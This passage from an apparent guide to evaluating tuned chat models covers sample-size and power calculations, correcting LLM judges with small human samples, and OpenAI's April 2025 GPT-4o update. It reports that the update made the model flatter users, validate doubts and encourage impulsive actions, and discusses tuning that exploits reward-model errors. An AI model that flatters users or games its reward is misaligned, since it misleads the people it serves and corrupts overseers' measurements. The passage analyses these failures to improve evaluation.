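These formulas assume that every comparison is independent, but choices by the same rater tend to be similar. If each rater makes *k* comparisons and the correlation between two choices by the same rater is ρ, then *n* comparisons are worth only

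$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of just 0.05, 780 comparisons are worth 400. The team would need about 1,520 comparisons from 76 raters to make up for this. With one rater per question, as in Yoshida and colleagues' evaluation, extra items measure that person's preference more precisely but provide no information about anyone else's.

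The same formula applies when several people judge the same pair of conversations. If their choices have a correlation of 0.3, three judgements on each of 100 pairs give about as much information as 188 independent comparisons. Spreading the 300 judgements over 300 different pairs would be more informative, but it would not show how often people disagree.

Ratings on a scale need a different calculation because both raters and replies vary. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. They then simulated such studies using the variation among raters and among items in several large datasets.

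With typical variation, three raters and 100 items were enough to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale took ten or more ratings per item.

Developers can simulate their own evaluation design in the same way. They assume a difference between the systems and a realistic amount of variation, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and apply the planned test to each. The design's power is the share of datasets in which the difference is significant and in the right direction.

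*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* also reports a suggestion that automatic metrics may be more reliable than human evaluations that are too small. This is plausible for random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. But a larger sample does not reduce a reward model's systematic errors, and tuning a system against that model can increase them.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

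An LLM judge can compare thousands of pairs at low cost, but its average may be wrong no matter how many pairs it compares. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how a small human sample can correct the result of a large automatic one. Developers measure the judge's average error on pairs that people have also compared, then subtract it from the judge's average on the larger set.

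Suppose a judge prefers the tuned system in 62% of 2,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, the judge prefers it in 61% and people prefer it in 54%. With *m* for the judge's verdict and *h* for the human one (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), *N* = 2,000 and *n* = 200, the corrected win rate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar m_N-(\bar m_n-\bar h_n)=62\%-(61\%-54\%)=55\%$$

The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m-h)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{N}}$$

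The first term depends on how often the judge and people disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the 200 pairs, with 17 counted as wins only by the judge and 3 only by people, the net difference is 14 pairs, or 7%. The variance of *m* − *h* is then 0.10 − 0.07² = 0.095, and the margin is 4.8 percentage points. If they disagree on 25% of the pairs, the variance is 0.245 and the margin is 7.2 points. The 200 human choices alone would give 54% with a margin of 6.9 points, so using the less accurate judge does not reduce the margin.

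*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving the judge a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar h_n+\lambda(\bar m_N-\bar m_n)$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human choices. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match people's. In the example, it is 0.75 with 10% disagreement and 0.46 with 25%.

An older correction comes from medical screening. The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of human-judged wins that the judge also counts as wins, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of human-judged losses that it also counts as losses. If *p̂* is the judge's win rate on the large sample, the estimate is

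$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

With 10% disagreement, the judge counts 105 of the 108 human-judged wins as wins and 75 of the 92 losses as losses. This gives (0.62 + 0.815 − 1) / (0.972 + 0.815 − 1), or about 0.55. The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdict does not depend on the right answer. Dividing by a small *J* greatly magnifies any error in the other numbers. Here are the results of all the methods, in per cent with 95% margins:

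| Method | Judge and people disagree on 10% | Judge and people disagree on 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 62.0 ± 2.1 | 62.0 ± 2.1 |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 54.0 ± 6.9 | 54.0 ± 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 55.0 ± 4.8 | 55.0 ± 7.2 |
| PPI++ | 54.7 ± 4.4 | 54.5 ± 6.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 55.3 ± 5.7 | 56.1 ± 12.8 |

The uncorrected judge gives the narrowest margin of error but the least trustworthy estimate, because that margin ignores the judge's bias. With the better judge, the original method's interval only just excludes 50%. To have 80% power at a true win rate of 55%, a team would still need about 475 human-labelled pairs alongside the 2,000 judged ones, which is far more than a quick spot check but fewer than the 780 it would need without a judge.

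The correction works with any automatic score, including the training reward, if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the comparisons under evaluation and developers did not use them to write the judge's prompt or train the reward model. If tuning has exploited the reward model, the human labels will produce a large correction. Frequent disagreement between the labels and the automatic score will widen the margin of error.

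### What happened with real human preferences

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. In each of 1,000 random splits, they treated 10% of the votes as the human sample and hid the rest. A sound 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 90% of the splits.

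For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. For one other, where the judge's errors happened to cancel, they contained it almost every time. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in all six combinations and were 27 to 30 points wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out very little.

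Even the PPI++ results were too imprecise for most decisions. The 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would, on their own, give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The judges, whose *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, therefore seem to have added no precision. *PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone, but with so few labels and such weak judges, developers should calculate both intervals. Individual votes are also noisy, and some of the disagreement between judges and human voters may be no greater than that between two people.

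Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan–Gladen method is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. The judge has to be right at least 85% of the time, assuming an unlimited number of judged pairs, equal sensitivity and specificity, and a true win rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so whether the method is worth using can depend on the task.

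### Error rates that differ between systems

The Rogan–Gladen method tolerates a change in the share of wins. In simulations, Lee and colleagues kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed but gave the human-labelled sample a different true success rate from the main one. Prediction-powered inference became biased, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed correct on average. This result supports measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new system only if those rates stay the same across systems.

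*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an LLM judge can rank two models in the wrong order, and that correcting its scores for judge error can make the result worse. The paper compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

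The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers (*J* = 0.38) than Gemma's (*J* = 0.09), so the shared correction increased the error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true difference.

These were factual questions rather than conversations, but the same problem could arise after tuning, because a judge may make different mistakes on the tuned model's replies. Human labels for the old model's replies are therefore a poor basis for correcting the new model's scores. In a pairwise evaluation, people should label a random sample of pairs from the two systems being compared.

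Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each system, along with the correction method, the number of human labels and the sources of uncertainty the interval covers. If *J* is low or differs greatly between systems, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. A shared correction can mislead even when the values of *J* are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the differences in *J* were within the margin of error, but the shared correction still produced a significant difference between the models.

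### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger human sample does not help if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI learned this after it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains the training changes. The update combined several, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It suspects that the thumbs ratings amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse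 in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI's checks before release gave different results. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of tasks. In A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance.

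OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and released the update because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B tests were not independent of the new reward. In such tests, OpenAI measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings. A favourable result could therefore mean that training had made users press the thumbs-up button more often. Testing more users would have measured their immediate approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good for them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term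 feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some users try new versions early. It also said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release even when A/B results were good, and that it would rely more on spot checks by experts.

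Both explanations come from OpenAI and give no figures. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so the contribution of each change is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the release decision failed, because OpenAI had a warning from its testers and no measurement that could confirm or dismiss it. It could, for example, have asked the model the same questions with opposite user opinions and measured how much the answers changed.

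### Interpreting results that disagree

The best starting point is the 95% confidence interval for the main question put to human evaluators. Suppose a team has decided that a win rate below 55% would not justify replacing its system. If people prefer the new version in 52% of 4,000 independent comparisons, the interval runs from 50.5% to 53.5%, so the improvement is statistically significant but too small. If they prefer it in 54% of 200, the interval runs from 47% to 61%, and the team cannot yet rule out either a worthwhile gain or a small loss.

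Before explaining a gap between a judge and people, developers should check whether it could be due to chance, using the pairs that both have assessed. In the earlier example, the judge gave a win rate 7 points higher than people did on the 200 shared pairs. The margin of error for that gap is 4.3 points if the judge and people disagree on 10% of pairs, and 6.9 points if they disagree on 25%. At 25%, the evidence that the judge is biased is only just significant, and developers should first collect more labels.

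If the gap is real, its pattern suggests where to look:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, but the held-out metric and human preference do not | Tuning exploited the reward model's errors | Read the highest-scoring replies and ask people to compare earlier saved versions |
| Reward and held-out metric rise, but people see no gain | Both metrics favour the same feature, such as length, or the human sample is too small | Calculate the human interval, then compare replies of similar length |
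| Reward stays flat, but people prefer the tuned system | The reward model misses a real improvement, or the two systems used different sampling settings | Repeat the comparison with the same settings and include a second set of the original's replies |
| People prefer the single replies but not the whole conversations | Repetition, contradictions or too many questions over several turns | Ask people to hold full conversations and mark specific faults |
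| Simulated users respond better, but real users do not | The model adapted to the simulator | Test with a different simulator, then run a small trial with people |
| Users approve, but expert testers are uneasy | Immediate appeal hides a harm that no metric measures | Delay the release and build a test for the specific concern |
| The average improves, but one kind of conversation gets worse | Gains on common requests outweigh losses on rarer ones | Collect a new sample of the affected conversations |
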